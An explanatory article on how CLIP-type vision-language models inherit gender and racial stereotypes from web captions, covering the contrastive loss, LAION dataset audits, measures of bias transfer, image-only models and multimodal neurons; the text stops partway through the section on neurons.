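# Inherited social bias in CLIP: how web captions pass on human stereotypes, and what has been tried against it

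## How CLIP learns from captions, and what counts as bias in it

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is an AI model that scores how well a piece of text fits an image. OpenAI released it in 2021 after training it on 400 million pictures from the web and their captions. It can sort or search pictures by almost any description a user types. It has also picked up regularities in how people on the web write about one another, such as which jobs they associate with women and which faces they associate with crime. These regularities are usually called inherited social bias. They enter a model through text that people wrote for other purposes, even if no developer chooses them.

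CLIP and later models built the same way (CLIP-type models) remain in wide use. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026), which tested 194 public models, lists uses including image retrieval, content moderation, recommendation and text-to-image generation. Many chatbots that accept pictures also use the image encoder from a CLIP-type model to convert a picture into numbers that a language model can process. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared 70 image encoders of various kinds in that role. Some recent production models, including Google's Gemma 4 12B, have no separate encoder and feed pixels straight to the language model. In smaller experiments, however, *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (Ge, Li and Qiu, 2026) found that a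 pretrained CLIP-type encoder still made a large difference. With the encoder, showing the model the document raised its accuracy on the digits in answers from 62% to 90%, compared with a gain of 2 to 3 points without the encoder.

### Two encoders and one loss

CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the text encoder turns a phrase into a list of the same length. Each list is called an embedding and can be pictured as an arrow in a space with several hundred dimensions. Images and text share this space, so they can be compared. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes the space as a unit sphere, which means that every arrow has length 1 and arrows differ only in direction.

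Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows point the same way. For embeddings a and b it is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

and runs from -1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). Values that look low can still mean a good match. When Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021), in *LAION-400M*, needed a cut-off for captions that fit their pictures, they settled on 0.3 after inspecting examples.

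At the start of training the encoders' weights are random and the similarities mean nothing. The training program then takes a batch of image-caption pairs, computes the similarity of every image with every caption, and adjusts both encoders so that matching pairs move together and mismatched ones apart. A single number, the loss, tells it how far the batch still is from that goal. For image i the loss is

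loss(i) = −ln ( exp(s(i,i)/T) / Σj exp(s(i,j)/T) )

where s(i,j) is the cosine similarity of image i and caption j, and T is a constant, the temperature, that controls how sharply differences count. The fraction inside the logarithm, the softmax, is the share of the total that falls to the right caption. A share of 1 gives a loss of 0, and smaller shares give larger losses. The same calculation then runs in the other direction, from each caption across all the images. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, write the full loss as the average over the images plus the average over the captions.

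Three invented pairs are enough to follow the arithmetic. The similarities partway through training might look like this, with the matching pairs on the diagonal:

| | "nurse on the night shift" | "engineer at the new bridge" | "our dog at the beach" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a woman in scrubs | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Photo of a man in a hard hat | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Photo of a dog on sand | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

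With T = 0.1, dividing the first row by T gives 3, 2 and 1, and exponentiating gives 20.1, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 30.2. The nurse caption's share is 20.1/30.2, or 0.67, so the loss for the first photo is −ln 0.67, or 0.408. The loss is also 0.408 for the second photo and 0.066 for the dog photo, which is easier to tell apart from the others. The average over the images is 0.294. The same calculation down the columns gives the loss for each caption. The nurse caption's scaled similarities are 3, 2 and 0, so the right photo gets a share of 0.71, for a loss of 0.349. The loss is 0.408 for the engineer caption and 0.095 for the dog caption, and the average over the captions is 0.284. The loss for the whole batch is 0.294 + 0.284 = 0.578.

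Real batches are much larger. In *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) trained with 86,000 to 88,000 pairs at a time. In a batch that size, the model has to match each caption about a person to the right picture among many pictures of other people, so any cue that rules out half of them is useful.

### Why a stereotype lowers the loss

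The scrubs distinguish the nurse's photo from the two wrong photos, and so does the fact that the person wearing them looks like a woman. If an adjustment moves the text embedding of "nurse on the night shift" towards whatever the image encoder extracts from pictures of women, the caption's similarity to its own photo might rise from 0.3 to 0.4, and its similarity to the man in the hard hat might fall from 0.2 to 0.1. If nothing else changes, its own photo's share rises from 0.71 to 0.94, and the loss for the batch drops from 0.578 to 0.348. The loss drops even though nobody labelled anyone's gender and none of the three captions mentions it.

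A picture of a male nurse in the next batch has the opposite effect, so the association left at the end of training depends on the proportions of women and men among the pictures captioned "nurse". As a simplified case, suppose that the collection holds as many pictures of women as of men, that 90% of the pictures captioned "nurse" show women, and that the model has to match the caption to one of two otherwise equally plausible pictures, one of a woman and one of a man. The average loss is lowest when the softmax gives the woman's picture a probability of 0.9. Its scaled similarity to the caption then has to exceed that of the man's picture by ln(0.9/0.1), about 2.2, which at a temperature of 0.1 is a gap of 0.22 in cosine similarity. The best gap would be 0.04 if 60% of the nurses were women, and zero only if the split were even.

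This is a special case of a general result. *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (2024) restates the proof that the similarity function with the lowest possible loss equals, up to a constant, the pointwise mutual information of image and text:

PMI(x, y) = ln ( p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) )

PMI compares how often two things occur together with how often they would do so by chance. In the nurse example it is ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 for women and ln(0.1/0.5) = −1.61 for men, and the difference is the same 2.2. Things that occur together in the data therefore end up close together in the embedding space. This applies to a hairstyle as much as to a stethoscope, because the formula has no term that separates what defines a nurse from what merely tends to accompany one. Gender matters most in a plain portrait, which has few other clues to the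 person's occupation, and least when the rest of the picture makes the occupation clear.

The theorem describes an ideal function that real encoders can only approximate, but Qu and Xie's experiments indicate that trained models come close enough to show the effect. They counted word pairs in the captions of LAION-400M, used an image generator to make 200,000 scenes that each combined a familiar object with a second thing, and tested whether a CLIP model trained on those captions could name the object. Accuracy correlated with the pair's PMI at 0.97. It was 14 percentage points higher for the 5% of images with the most expected pairings than for the 5% with the least expected. PMI corrects for how common each word is, so rare words cannot explain the gap. When Qu and Xie pasted small pictures of other objects into real photographs, the correlation was 0.75. It was 0.62 to 0.70 for the answers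 of LLaVA, a chatbot-style model that uses CLIP's image encoder. These tests involved objects, not social groups, so they support the mechanism but leave open how strongly it acts on gender or race.

### Captions and labels

Before CLIP, developers usually trained image classifiers on a fixed list of labels. ImageNet, the best-known benchmark of this kind, has 1,000 classes, and human annotators checked its pictures against them. Such a classifier can also pick up stereotypes. If most pictures in a "nurse" class show women, it can use a person's apparent gender to predict the label. But it can only output labels on its list, so a model trained on 1,000 names of animals and household objects cannot label anyone "criminal" or "trustworthy".

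CLIP instead learns from natural language supervision, meaning free text that happens to accompany an image. Much of it is alt text, the description a web page supplies for readers who cannot see the picture. Such text contains much that no annotator would have been asked to supply, such as names, job titles, compliments, insults, and the subject of the news story the picture illustrates. CLIP places all of these words in its embedding space according to the pictures they appeared with.

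Captions also describe the image as a whole and not the individuals in it, as Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) point out in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. If a press photo of a suspect's neighbours has the word "suspect" in its caption, training links the word to the neighbours' faces. And caption writers omit what they take for granted. Someone who thinks of doctors as men will write "doctor" under a photo of a man and "female doctor" under a photo of a woman. Over many such captions, CLIP comes to associate "doctor" more with men, even if the web has plenty of photos of women doctors.

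### OpenAI's 400 million pairs and the open copies

OpenAI has only outlined how it collected CLIP's training data. It compiled 500,000 search queries: every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, pairs of words that often appear together, the titles of popular Wikipedia articles, and the entries of WordNet, a lexical database. It then searched unnamed public internet sources for image-text pairs whose text contained one of the queries, and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query.

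In *Demystifying CLIP Data*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2023) at Meta tried to reconstruct OpenAI's procedure for selecting CLIP's training data. They applied a reconstructed query list to Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found 1.6 billion matching pairs. The matches were spread very unevenly across the queries. About 114,000 queries had none, while the 16,000 queries with more than 20,000 matches each accounted for 94.5% of the total. "Photo" alone had 54 million. Capping each query at 20,000 matches flattens this distribution. Models trained on the result did slightly better on ImageNet than OpenAI's own (70.8% against 68.3% for one model size), which suggests that the reconstruction is reasonable, although Xu and colleagues had to estimate some of the thresholds.

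The cap limits how many captions with the word "nurse" enter the collection, but it doesn't control who appears in the pictures beside them. OpenAI's paper on CLIP described the pairs as unfiltered and uncurated, and said that CLIP models learn many social biases from them as a result. Since the queries do select by topic, "unfiltered" has to refer to what the pairs show and say about people.

OpenAI published the weights of its trained CLIP models but not the image-caption pairs used to train them. Outsiders could measure the associations in CLIP but could not count how often "nurse" had accompanied a picture of a woman, so they could not tell how much of an association came from the data. LAION-400M, an open dataset released by a volunteer community in 2021, provided a partial substitute. Schuhmann and colleagues extracted images with alt text from Common Crawl, dropped texts of fewer than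 five characters and images under 5 kilobytes, removed duplicates, and kept the 413 million pairs whose image and text had a cosine similarity of at least 0.3. They computed the similarity scores with OpenAI's CLIP, and Xu and colleagues object that such a filter copies some of the closed dataset's properties into the open one. An association already in CLIP could therefore affect which new pairs were kept.

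OpenCLIP, an open-source project, provides models trained on LAION data. Cherti and colleagues used its code to train CLIP's architectures on this data and compared the results with OpenAI's models. In one pair with identical architecture, the open model scored 75.2% on ImageNet and OpenAI's scored 75.5%. In an image search test, the open model found the right picture among its first five results 71.1% of the time, against 61.1% for OpenAI's. Batch size was the main remaining difference in training, and control experiments showed that it changed results by no more than half a point, so Cherti and colleagues attribute the divergence to the training data. A count of LAION's captions is therefore direct evidence about models trained on LAION, but applies to OpenAI's CLIP only by analogy.

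### From a description to a classifier

CLIP was trained to match pictures with captions, but most people use it to sort or find pictures. Zero-shot classification uses this matching to sort pictures without further training. The user writes a description for each class, typically "a photo of a" followed by the class name. The text encoder embeds the descriptions, the image encoder embeds the picture, and the program returns the class whose description has the highest cosine similarity to the picture. Users often write several phrasings for each class and average their embeddings. Sarridis and colleagues used 80 for ImageNet.

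If a photo of a woman in a white coat has a similarity of 0.26 to "a photo of a nurse" and 0.24 to "a photo of a doctor", the answer is "nurse". OpenAI's released models use a temperature of about 0.01, at which the softmax turns this gap of 0.02 into probabilities of 88% and 12%. An association that shifts similarity by a few hundredths can therefore decide the outcome. The method also always returns one of the descriptions it is given, even if none of them fits. Sarridis and colleagues note that because the method has no task-specific training stage, there is no point at which a developer would correct a bias before it reaches users.

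### Three things called bias

Research on CLIP uses the word bias for at least three different measurements.

Unequal accuracy means that a model makes more mistakes for some groups than for others. One common measure is worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy in any group of test pictures. Sarridis and colleagues apply it to the task of telling blond from non-blond celebrities. Hair colour and gender together make four groups, and accuracy is usually lowest for blond men, the rarest group. Average accuracy doesn't show this, because such a small group hardly affects it.

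Stereotyped association concerns the embedding space itself and requires no right answer. The question is whether a word such as "nurse" lies closer to pictures of one group than to pictures of another. The standard measure is the association effect size, which Girrbach and colleagues define for a word c, a set F of pictures of women and a set M of pictures of men as

d(c) = ( mean similarity of c to F − mean similarity of c to M ) / ( standard deviation of the similarities of c to all pictures in F and M )

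"Women" and "men" here refer to perceived gender, which an annotator or classifier judges from appearance and which may differ from how the person identifies. Suppose "nurse" has similarities of 0.27, 0.26, 0.25 and 0.24 to four pictures of women, and 0.24, 0.23, 0.22 and 0.21 to four pictures of men. The means are 0.255 and 0.225, a difference of 0.03. Dividing this by the standard deviation of all eight values, 0.02, gives d = 1.5. The word is more similar on average to the pictures of women when d is positive, and to the pictures of men when d is negative.

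Dividing by the standard deviation makes words comparable even when their raw similarities differ in level, but it also makes the result depend on the pictures. The same gap of 0.03 gives a larger d for a uniform set of studio portraits than for a mixed set of snapshots, because the portraits have less spread. The usual rules of thumb for Cohen's d, under which 0.8 is a large effect, do not apply. Cohen's d divides by the spread within each group and would be 2.3 on these eight numbers. The association effect size divides by the spread across both groups together, which includes the difference between them, so it cannot exceed 2 when the groups are of equal size.

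Skewed representation is a property of a list of results, such as a search for "engineer" in which nine of the first ten people are men. Measures such as Bias@K quantify the imbalance. The cause may be an association in the model or an archive with few pictures of female engineers. *CLIP the Bias* (2024) distinguishes two related problems in training data. Representation bias concerns how often each group appears, and association bias concerns how often a group appears with a particular concept. Equal numbers of women and men overall would remove representation bias but could leave association bias intact. Whether a list counts as skewed also depends on the standard of comparison, such as an even split or the actual share of women among engineers.

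All three measurements matter partly because of representational harm, which comes from how a system depicts a group rather than from the loss of a job or a loan. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), following earlier work on image tagging, defines it as beliefs about social groups that reproduce unjust hierarchies. That earlier work distinguishes several types. Stereotyping applies oversimplified beliefs to a group, demeaning casts its members as less worthy of respect, and erasing fails to recognise them or what belongs to them. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) cites image taggers that systematically applied the tag "nurse" to female doctors and, as a case of erasure, a tagger that does not apply "person" to pictures of people in hijabs. Two further types are imposing an identity on people without their consent and presenting the link between looks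 and a social group as natural. Studies of bias risk both when they sort faces by perceived gender or race. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022) adds that researchers cannot measure such harms directly and can only infer them from what they can observe. An effect size of 1.5 for "nurse" is one such observation, and whether the association it measures harms anyone depends on how a system built on the model uses it.

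## What web captions say about people, and how much of it the model absorbs

Soon after LAION-400M appeared in 2021, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, typed everyday words into a public search page for the dataset. Words such as "Asian", "Nigerian", "aunty" and "Latina" returned pictures from pornographic sites. The search page ranked pictures with CLIP, so the results could have reflected CLIP's own associations as much as the data. They therefore counted captions directly. Of the 37,769 captions that contained "Latina", 28.2% had a word such as "porn" or "sex" in the caption or in the image's web address. The share was 34.1% for "Desi", a word for people of South Asian origin, and 16.4% for "nun".

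These counts are rough. The list of seven words included "hot" and "adult", which have innocent uses, and if the filter matched parts of words, it would also have caught "photo" and "hotel". There is no figure for captions in general to compare the counts with. LAION's CLIP-based flag rated 4,013 of the 10,658 suspicious "Latina" pairs as unlikely to be pornographic. Birhane and colleagues take this as evidence that the flag is unreliable, though the word list may also have caught harmless pairs.

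Birhane and colleagues also tested the CLIP filter that had selected LAION's pairs, using a portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins. A caption calling her an astronaut scored 0.28 for similarity to the picture, just under LAION's cut-off of 0.3. One calling her a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit scored 0.31. If the web had contained the picture with each caption, LAION would have kept only the pair with the housewife caption. The researchers made up the captions as a demonstration, so the example shows that the filter can favour a stereotype but not how often it does.

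### Labelling 200 million people

Searching a dataset by hand can show that it contains something, but not how common that is among all its pictures of people. Captions alone can't show this either, because many don't mention the person's gender or race. Girrbach and colleagues therefore labelled the people in LAION's images. LAION distributes links rather than pictures, and some links no longer worked, but the researchers' copy from September 2022 still held 375.7 million image-caption pairs, 90.7% of the original.

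The object detector YOLO11 drew about 277 million boxes around people. A human annotator checked 200 images and found the boxes correct in 82.5% of them. In 10% the detector had boxed something that was not a person, and in 7.5% it had missed someone. Girrbach and colleagues then dropped boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because gender labels become unreliable at that size. That left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images.

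Three models that can answer questions about pictures (InternVL3, Phi-3.5-Vision and LLaVA-1.6) each labelled the gender in 3 million boxes as male, female, mixed or unclear. Boxes on which all three agreed became training examples for a smaller classifier, which then labelled the whole dataset. For the rare "mixed" label, agreement between two models was sometimes enough. The classifier was right on 97.2% of held-out examples, but these had passed the same agreement test, so they were easier than average. On two outside datasets with human labels, its accuracy was 95% and 90%.

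Girrbach and colleagues used an extra step to classify people by race. They first collected pictures whose captions contained a country name or another term linked to one of seven groups, and kept a picture only if all three models chose the group that the caption suggested. All three agreed with the caption for 33.5% of the candidate pictures in the Black category, but only 2.7% in the Latino category. The resulting classifier reached 87.4% accuracy.

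Two people then labelled 648 images independently. Girrbach and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. For race, the classifier's average kappa with the annotators was 0.638, and the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.654. The classifier therefore agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other, but their own agreement was only moderate. They often disagreed about who looked White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and about who looked East Asian or Southeast Asian. For gender, the classifier never confused men with women in this sample. Its disagreements with the annotators were about people they had labelled unclear or mixed.

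### Who appears, and beside which words

About 42% of the boxes show men, 35% show women, and the rest are mixed or unclear. Only 17% of the images show both men and women, so most captions about people accompany a picture in which only one gender is visible. More than half of the boxes have no clear race label. White people make up about 28% of all boxes, roughly four times the share of the next group, Black people. The true White share is probably higher, because the classifier labels White people "unclear" more often than others. CC12M, a separate web dataset of 12 million pairs, has a similar composition.

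Girrbach and colleagues then selected the images whose captions contain any of 63 crime words, such as "thief", "arrest" and "fraud", and compared each group's share of these images with its share of the whole dataset. Men appear 57% more often than expected. People perceived as Middle Eastern appear 206% more often and people perceived as Black 51% more often. The increases are smaller for people perceived as Southeast Asian (20%), Latino (19%) and South Asian (13%), while people perceived as White and East Asian both appear 22% less often.

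Invented counts make these percentages easier to read. Suppose that 5% of all images with a clear race label show Middle Eastern people, and that 1,000 such images have a crime word in the caption. If crime words had nothing to do with appearance, about 50 of the 1,000 would show Middle Eastern people. If the actual number is 153, the relative change is

153/50 − 1 = 2.06, or +206%

Suppose that 60% of all images show White people. The expected number is then 600, and a 22% drop leaves 468, which is 132 fewer. By comparison, the 206% increase adds 103 images. Percentages of this kind are largest for small groups, and a group that makes up half of the images cannot rise by more than 100%.

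A caption can contain a crime word without describing the person pictured as a criminal. "Arrest" can appear under a photo of a police officer, the list includes "acquittal", and "battery" usually refers to the electrical kind. The counts therefore measure which people appear in pictures captioned with crime words. This distinction matters little for CLIP, because training associates the whole caption with the whole picture.

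The tone of the captions also differs between groups. Girrbach and colleagues scored it with VADER, a program that rates text from −1 to 1 mainly by looking up words in a list. Among captions with nonzero scores, 33% of those for images of men were negative, compared with 21% for women. The Middle Eastern group had the highest share of negative captions, at 40%, and the lowest average score, at 0.03, compared with about 0.11 for White and Southeast Asian people. The difference between men and women also appeared with a trained sentiment classifier.

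A hate-speech detector gave the opposite ranking, flagging more captions as hateful for images of women than for images of men at every threshold. Many high-scoring captions were pornographic, which fits what Birhane and colleagues had seen in their searches. *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023) had already found hateful text in samples of LAION captions with the same software. The detector was trained on data about hostility towards women and immigrants, so it may overlook hostility towards men. Still, the two results are compatible, because captions about women can be friendlier on average and also include more of the most degrading text.

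To get a broader view of what appears with each group, Girrbach and colleagues had InternVL3 describe every person. They then matched the descriptions to a list of 2,392 topics using sparse autoencoders, networks that break an embedding into recurring features. The table lists some of the topics with the highest PMI for each group.

| Perceived group | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black | basketball, football, assault and injury | gymnastics, poverty and hunger, skin and beauty |
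| East Asian | anime and comics, video games, martial arts | anime and comics, Chinese culture, schools and languages |
| Latino | bull and horse riding, luxury cars, soccer and rugby | off-road motorcycling, nutrition, women's rights |
| Middle Eastern | Islam, firearms, the military | Islam, data protection, archaeology |
| South Asian | kabaddi, cricket, Indian religions | Indian religions, traditional music, Bollywood |
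| Southeast Asian | Buddhism, martial arts, labour | fruit and vegetables, markets, natural medicine |
| White | men's health, ice hockey, management | beauty pageants, pregnancy, flowers |

Some entries are hard to interpret, such as data protection for Middle Eastern women. Others are unsurprising, because the race classifier learned from pictures whose captions named countries. The more telling contrast is between the generic topics for White people, such as health and pregnancy, and the topics of war and weapons for Middle Eastern men. However, the topics come from InternVL3's descriptions of the pictures, not from web captions, and CLIP did not train on those descriptions.

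### From caption counts to CLIP's associations

To find out how much of this pattern models absorb, Girrbach and colleagues compared the data word by word with CLIP-type models trained on it. Most of the words came from a list of social categories, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", of which 2,261 appear in at least 100 captions.

Among captions that contain a word such as "sailor" and whose pictures show only men or only women, the share with pictures of women is the word's bias in the data. Its bias in a trained model is its association effect size, which is positive if the word leans towards women. Each word becomes a point on a graph, with the share of women on one axis and the effect size on the other. If the points lie close to a straight line, the model's associations follow the counts in its training data. Girrbach and colleagues call this first-order bias transfer, because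 it uses only direct co-occurrence of a word and a gender.

The usual measure of how well a line fits is R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors around the line) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

In an invented example, captions containing four different words accompany pictures of women 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the time, and the words' effect sizes are −0.6, 0.2, −0.2 and 0.6. The best-fitting line predicts effect sizes of −0.48, −0.16, 0.16 and 0.48. The squared errors add up to 0.288. The mean effect size is 0, and the squared deviations from it add up to 0.8. R² is therefore 1 − 0.288/0.8 = 0.64.

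For one CLIP-type model trained on LAION-400M, R² was 0.71 when the pictures used to compute the effect sizes came from LAION-400M itself, and 0.57 and 0.64 with pictures from two other datasets. These values correspond to correlations between 0.75 and 0.84, which is high for thousands of words. The trends were similar across 12 CLIP models. Girrbach and colleagues also used two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce up to 100 usable pictures per word, and compared the share of women in these pictures with the share in the data. R² was 0.64 for one version and 0.63 for the other.

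Girrbach and colleagues report that a linear fit predicts 60–70% of gender bias, meaning that it accounts for roughly that much of the variance between words. It predicts which words lean towards women, which lean towards men, and how they rank. This does not show that balancing the data would remove 60–70% of the bias, because nobody changed the data and retrained the model. Other causes could affect both the words' gender shares in the data and the model's associations. Words that share captions can influence each other, so "surgeon" might lean towards men partly because it appears beside "doctor". OpenAI's CLIP was also used to filter the pairs in LAION-400M, so its associations may have helped to produce the shares that now predict the new models' associations.

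R² also doesn't measure amplification, meaning whether a model exaggerates the imbalance in its data. Doubling all four effect sizes in the invented example leaves R² at 0.64, and so does subtracting 1 from each, which makes every word lean towards men. The unexplained 30–40% doesn't measure amplification either, because it includes label errors, chance variation for rare words and indirect associations between words, as well as anything the training process adds.

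In the most male-dominated categories, CLIP's association with men is stronger than a straight line would predict. This fits the simplified nurse case, in which the best gap, ln(p/(1 − p)) for a share p of women, grows faster in size as p approaches 0 or 1, but allowing for a curve raised R² by only one to three points. Words whose pictures show about as many women as men also tend to lean towards men in CLIP. PMI would predict a slight lean towards women, since an even split is more female than the dataset as a whole. The lean towards men could be a bias that the model adds, or it could depend on the pictures chosen to represent each gender.

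Stable Diffusion allows a more direct comparison, because both axes show a share of women. For many categories with mostly women in the data, the model still generated mostly men. This looks like a real shift towards men, but Stable Diffusion trained on subsets of LAION-5B, a larger collection, while the counts come from LAION-400M.

The fit was weaker (lower R²) for So-B-IT, a word list with many adjectives that often appear in captions about things other than people. For 59 crime words and 42 personality traits, Girrbach and colleagues found only a low positive correlation between the data and the model. Nearly all the crime words lean towards men in both, but the data hardly predict which ones lean furthest, possibly because words that all lean the same way leave little variation to predict. The test for race was inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people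 who are not White. The large imbalances for Middle Eastern and Black people are well documented in the captions, but the evidence for a word-by-word link to the model comes from gender.

In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) ran 26 association tests on 131 CLIP-type models. The choice of training dataset predicted the strength of the associations better than any other design factor they examined, and the architecture made little difference. This evidence is also correlational, but it covers race and age as well as gender.

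### Could the labelling models have produced the result?

The models that labelled LAION-400M were all trained on web data. If they share CLIP's stereotypes, the comparison is partly circular. For example, if a classifier tends to label a masked person in scrubs as a woman, the measured share of women for "nurse" rises for the same reason that CLIP places "nurse" near women, and the correlation looks stronger than it is. Requiring three models to agree removes errors specific to one model, but not a stereotype that all three share.

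For gender, the effect is probably small. The labelling models received only the cropped person and not the caption, and the human check found no men labelled as women or the reverse. It did find that the classifier sometimes inferred gender from clothing when the person was mostly hidden, which could matter. The 648 images were balanced by gender and race but not by occupation, so errors could still be concentrated in particular jobs. The comparison was also run with different pictures on the model's side. R² was highest, at 0.71, with LAION pictures that the three models had labelled, and 0.64 with pictures from Phase, a dataset labelled by people. The data side used automatic labels in both cases, but the result doesn't depend on using them on both sides.

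The race labels are more vulnerable. The classifier learned what "Middle Eastern" looks like from pictures whose captions contained words such as "Iraq", "Syria" or "Arab", and many such pictures come from news about war and terrorism. If the classifier picked up dress or surroundings typical of news photos, it will label more people "Middle Eastern" in pictures whose captions mention crime, and the figure of 206% could be too high. The human annotators are only a limited check, since they also disagreed about who looks Middle Eastern. An excess this large is unlikely to be entirely an artefact, but its exact size is less certain than the figure for men.

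### Models trained on pictures alone

Captions cannot be the only source of bias, because image models that never use text also show it. In *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, Steed and Caliskan (2020) tested two such models, both trained on ImageNet pictures without their labels. iGPT learns by predicting the next pixel, and SimCLRv2 learns to recognise that two altered (e.g. cropped or blurred) versions of a picture come from the same original.

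Such models have no text encoder, so the test has to compare pictures with pictures. For gender and career, Steed and Caliskan collected 40 pictures each of men and women, and 21 each for "career" and "family", such as offices and homes. For each picture w of a person they computed

s(w) = mean similarity to career pictures − mean similarity to family pictures

The effect size has the same form as for words, except that s replaces the similarity to a word and the women's mean is subtracted from the men's. It was 0.62 for iGPT and 0.74 for SimCLRv2, so both models placed men closer to careers and women closer to families. Both also placed Black people closer to weapons and White people closer to tools.

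Of 15 associations known from psychological experiments on people, 8 appeared in at least one of the models, although one of these is the harmless preference for flowers over insects. The threshold for significance was lenient (p < 0.1). With 15 tests on each of two models, about 3 of the 30 results would pass by chance if there were no real associations, and 13 passed. Some of the picture sets were very small. With six pictures per group, iGPT appeared to associate Black people with pleasant things more than it did White people, though not significantly (−0.62). With 40 pictures per group, the direction reversed and the effect was large and significant (1.16). The overall pattern is convincing, but individual results can depend on a few pictures.

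Steed and Caliskan point to what people photograph to explain how a model can learn such things without words. In a comparable web dataset, pictures of women are more often set in homes and hotels, and pictures of men on construction and industrial sites. A model that learns which visual elements occur together will also learn these patterns. Some of the measured bias may have a simpler source. *A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers* (2023) traced a substantial part of the associations with skin tone and weight in a model's early layers to basic features such as pixel brightness. Language had also shaped the training pictures indirectly, since ImageNet's creators found them by searching the web for category names.

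*Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images* (Goyal, Duval and colleagues, 2022) examines whether models trained without labels on more varied pictures do better. The researchers trained SEER, a series of image models, on a billion random public Instagram pictures without any text. They then tested how well the models' embeddings group faces by gender. For each of 2,982 face pictures of people who had stated their gender, they found the most similar face in a second dataset and checked whether its gender label matched. The table gives the percentage of matches.

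| Model | Training pictures | Labels used | Men | Women | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | ImageNet | yes | 91.8 | 67.5 | 24 |
| SwAV | ImageNet | no | 93.0 | 62.1 | 31 |
| SEER | Instagram | no | 96.1 | 86.7 | 9 |
| SEER, 10 billion parameters | Instagram | no | 95.8 | 93.9 | 2 |

The supervised model, SwAV and the smaller SEER model have the same architecture, so their results can be compared more directly. Training on ImageNet without labels rather than with them widened the gap from 24 to 31 points, while keeping the unlabelled method and switching from ImageNet to Instagram pictures narrowed it from 31 to 9. Changing the pictures therefore had a larger effect than removing the labels. The reason is less clear, because the Instagram set was far larger and more varied than ImageNet and contained many more pictures of people.

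Training without labels made the first problem worse but led to fewer harmful predictions. Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned every model to name what is in a picture. The supervised model then gave between 1.8% and 6.0% of faces an animal label such as "ape" or "swine", depending on skin tone and gender. For SwAV, trained on the same ImageNet pictures without labels, the range was 0.1% to 0.3%. Both tests measure errors, not stereotyped associations, and Goyal and colleagues warn against treating the results as proof that a model is safe to use.

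None of these studies isolates the effect of captions, because CLIP differs from SEER and iGPT in its pictures, size and architecture as well as in its use of text. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a cleaner design in *Data or Language Supervision*. They trained CLIP and DINO, a method that uses only pictures, on the same data with the same architecture, and the two reached similar accuracy on ImageNet. CLIP's embeddings responded more to the category of an object and to text in the picture, while DINO's responded more to colour and style. If the same holds for people, captions should strengthen associations with social roles and weaken those that come from brightness or background. Liu and colleagues compared the models on ImageNet and on 20 sets of questions about pictures. Running Steed and Caliskan's tests on such a matched pair would test that prediction, but would still leave out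 associations with words such as "criminal", which a model trained only on pictures cannot express.

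## Concept neurons and attention heads inside the image encoder

CLIP's image encoder computes an embedding in a series of layers. Each layer consists of neurons, small units that each combine numbers from the previous layer into one new number, the activation. Neurons in the first layers typically respond to something simple, such as an edge or a patch of colour. In layers near the end, a single neuron can respond to a whole subject, in some cases including a stereotype about it.

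In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined the last convolutional layer of the image encoder in four CLIP models. Most of their results come from a mid-sized model with about 2,560 neurons in that layer. One of these neurons responds to photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes, comic drawings of the character, spiders, and pictures of the word "spider". Goh and colleagues call such units multimodal neurons. They took the idea from neuroscience, where a 2005 study described a human brain cell that responded to photographs and drawings of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. An older image model, Inception, has a face neuron that hardly responds to drawings or text.

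The text appears in the picture itself. The image encoder never receives the caption, so it can respond to the word "spider" only because it has learned to recognize the written word from the pixels.

### How to find out what a neuron responds to

Goh and colleagues combined several methods to work out what each neuron detects. The first, feature visualisation, produces an artificial picture that strongly activates a neuron. A program starts with some picture, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the neuron, changes the pixels to increase its activation, and repeats this many times. For the Spider-Man neuron, the result should contain costumes, webs or spiders. If a neuron responds to several kinds of picture, the program tends to mix them together. Goh and colleagues therefore trained a simple classifier to recognise one kind of picture, such as faces or indoor scenes,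 and used it to steer the program towards that kind.

They also ran a large collection of real pictures through the encoder and looked at those that activated the neuron most. As a further test, they rendered English words as black text on a white background and recorded which words activated it most.

All of these methods use a neuron's strongest responses, which are rare. To see what a neuron does the rest of the time, Goh and colleagues divided the range from its lowest to its highest activation into equal intervals and drew the same number of pictures from each. A person then sorted the pictures into categories without knowing the activations, to measure each category's share at each level of activation.

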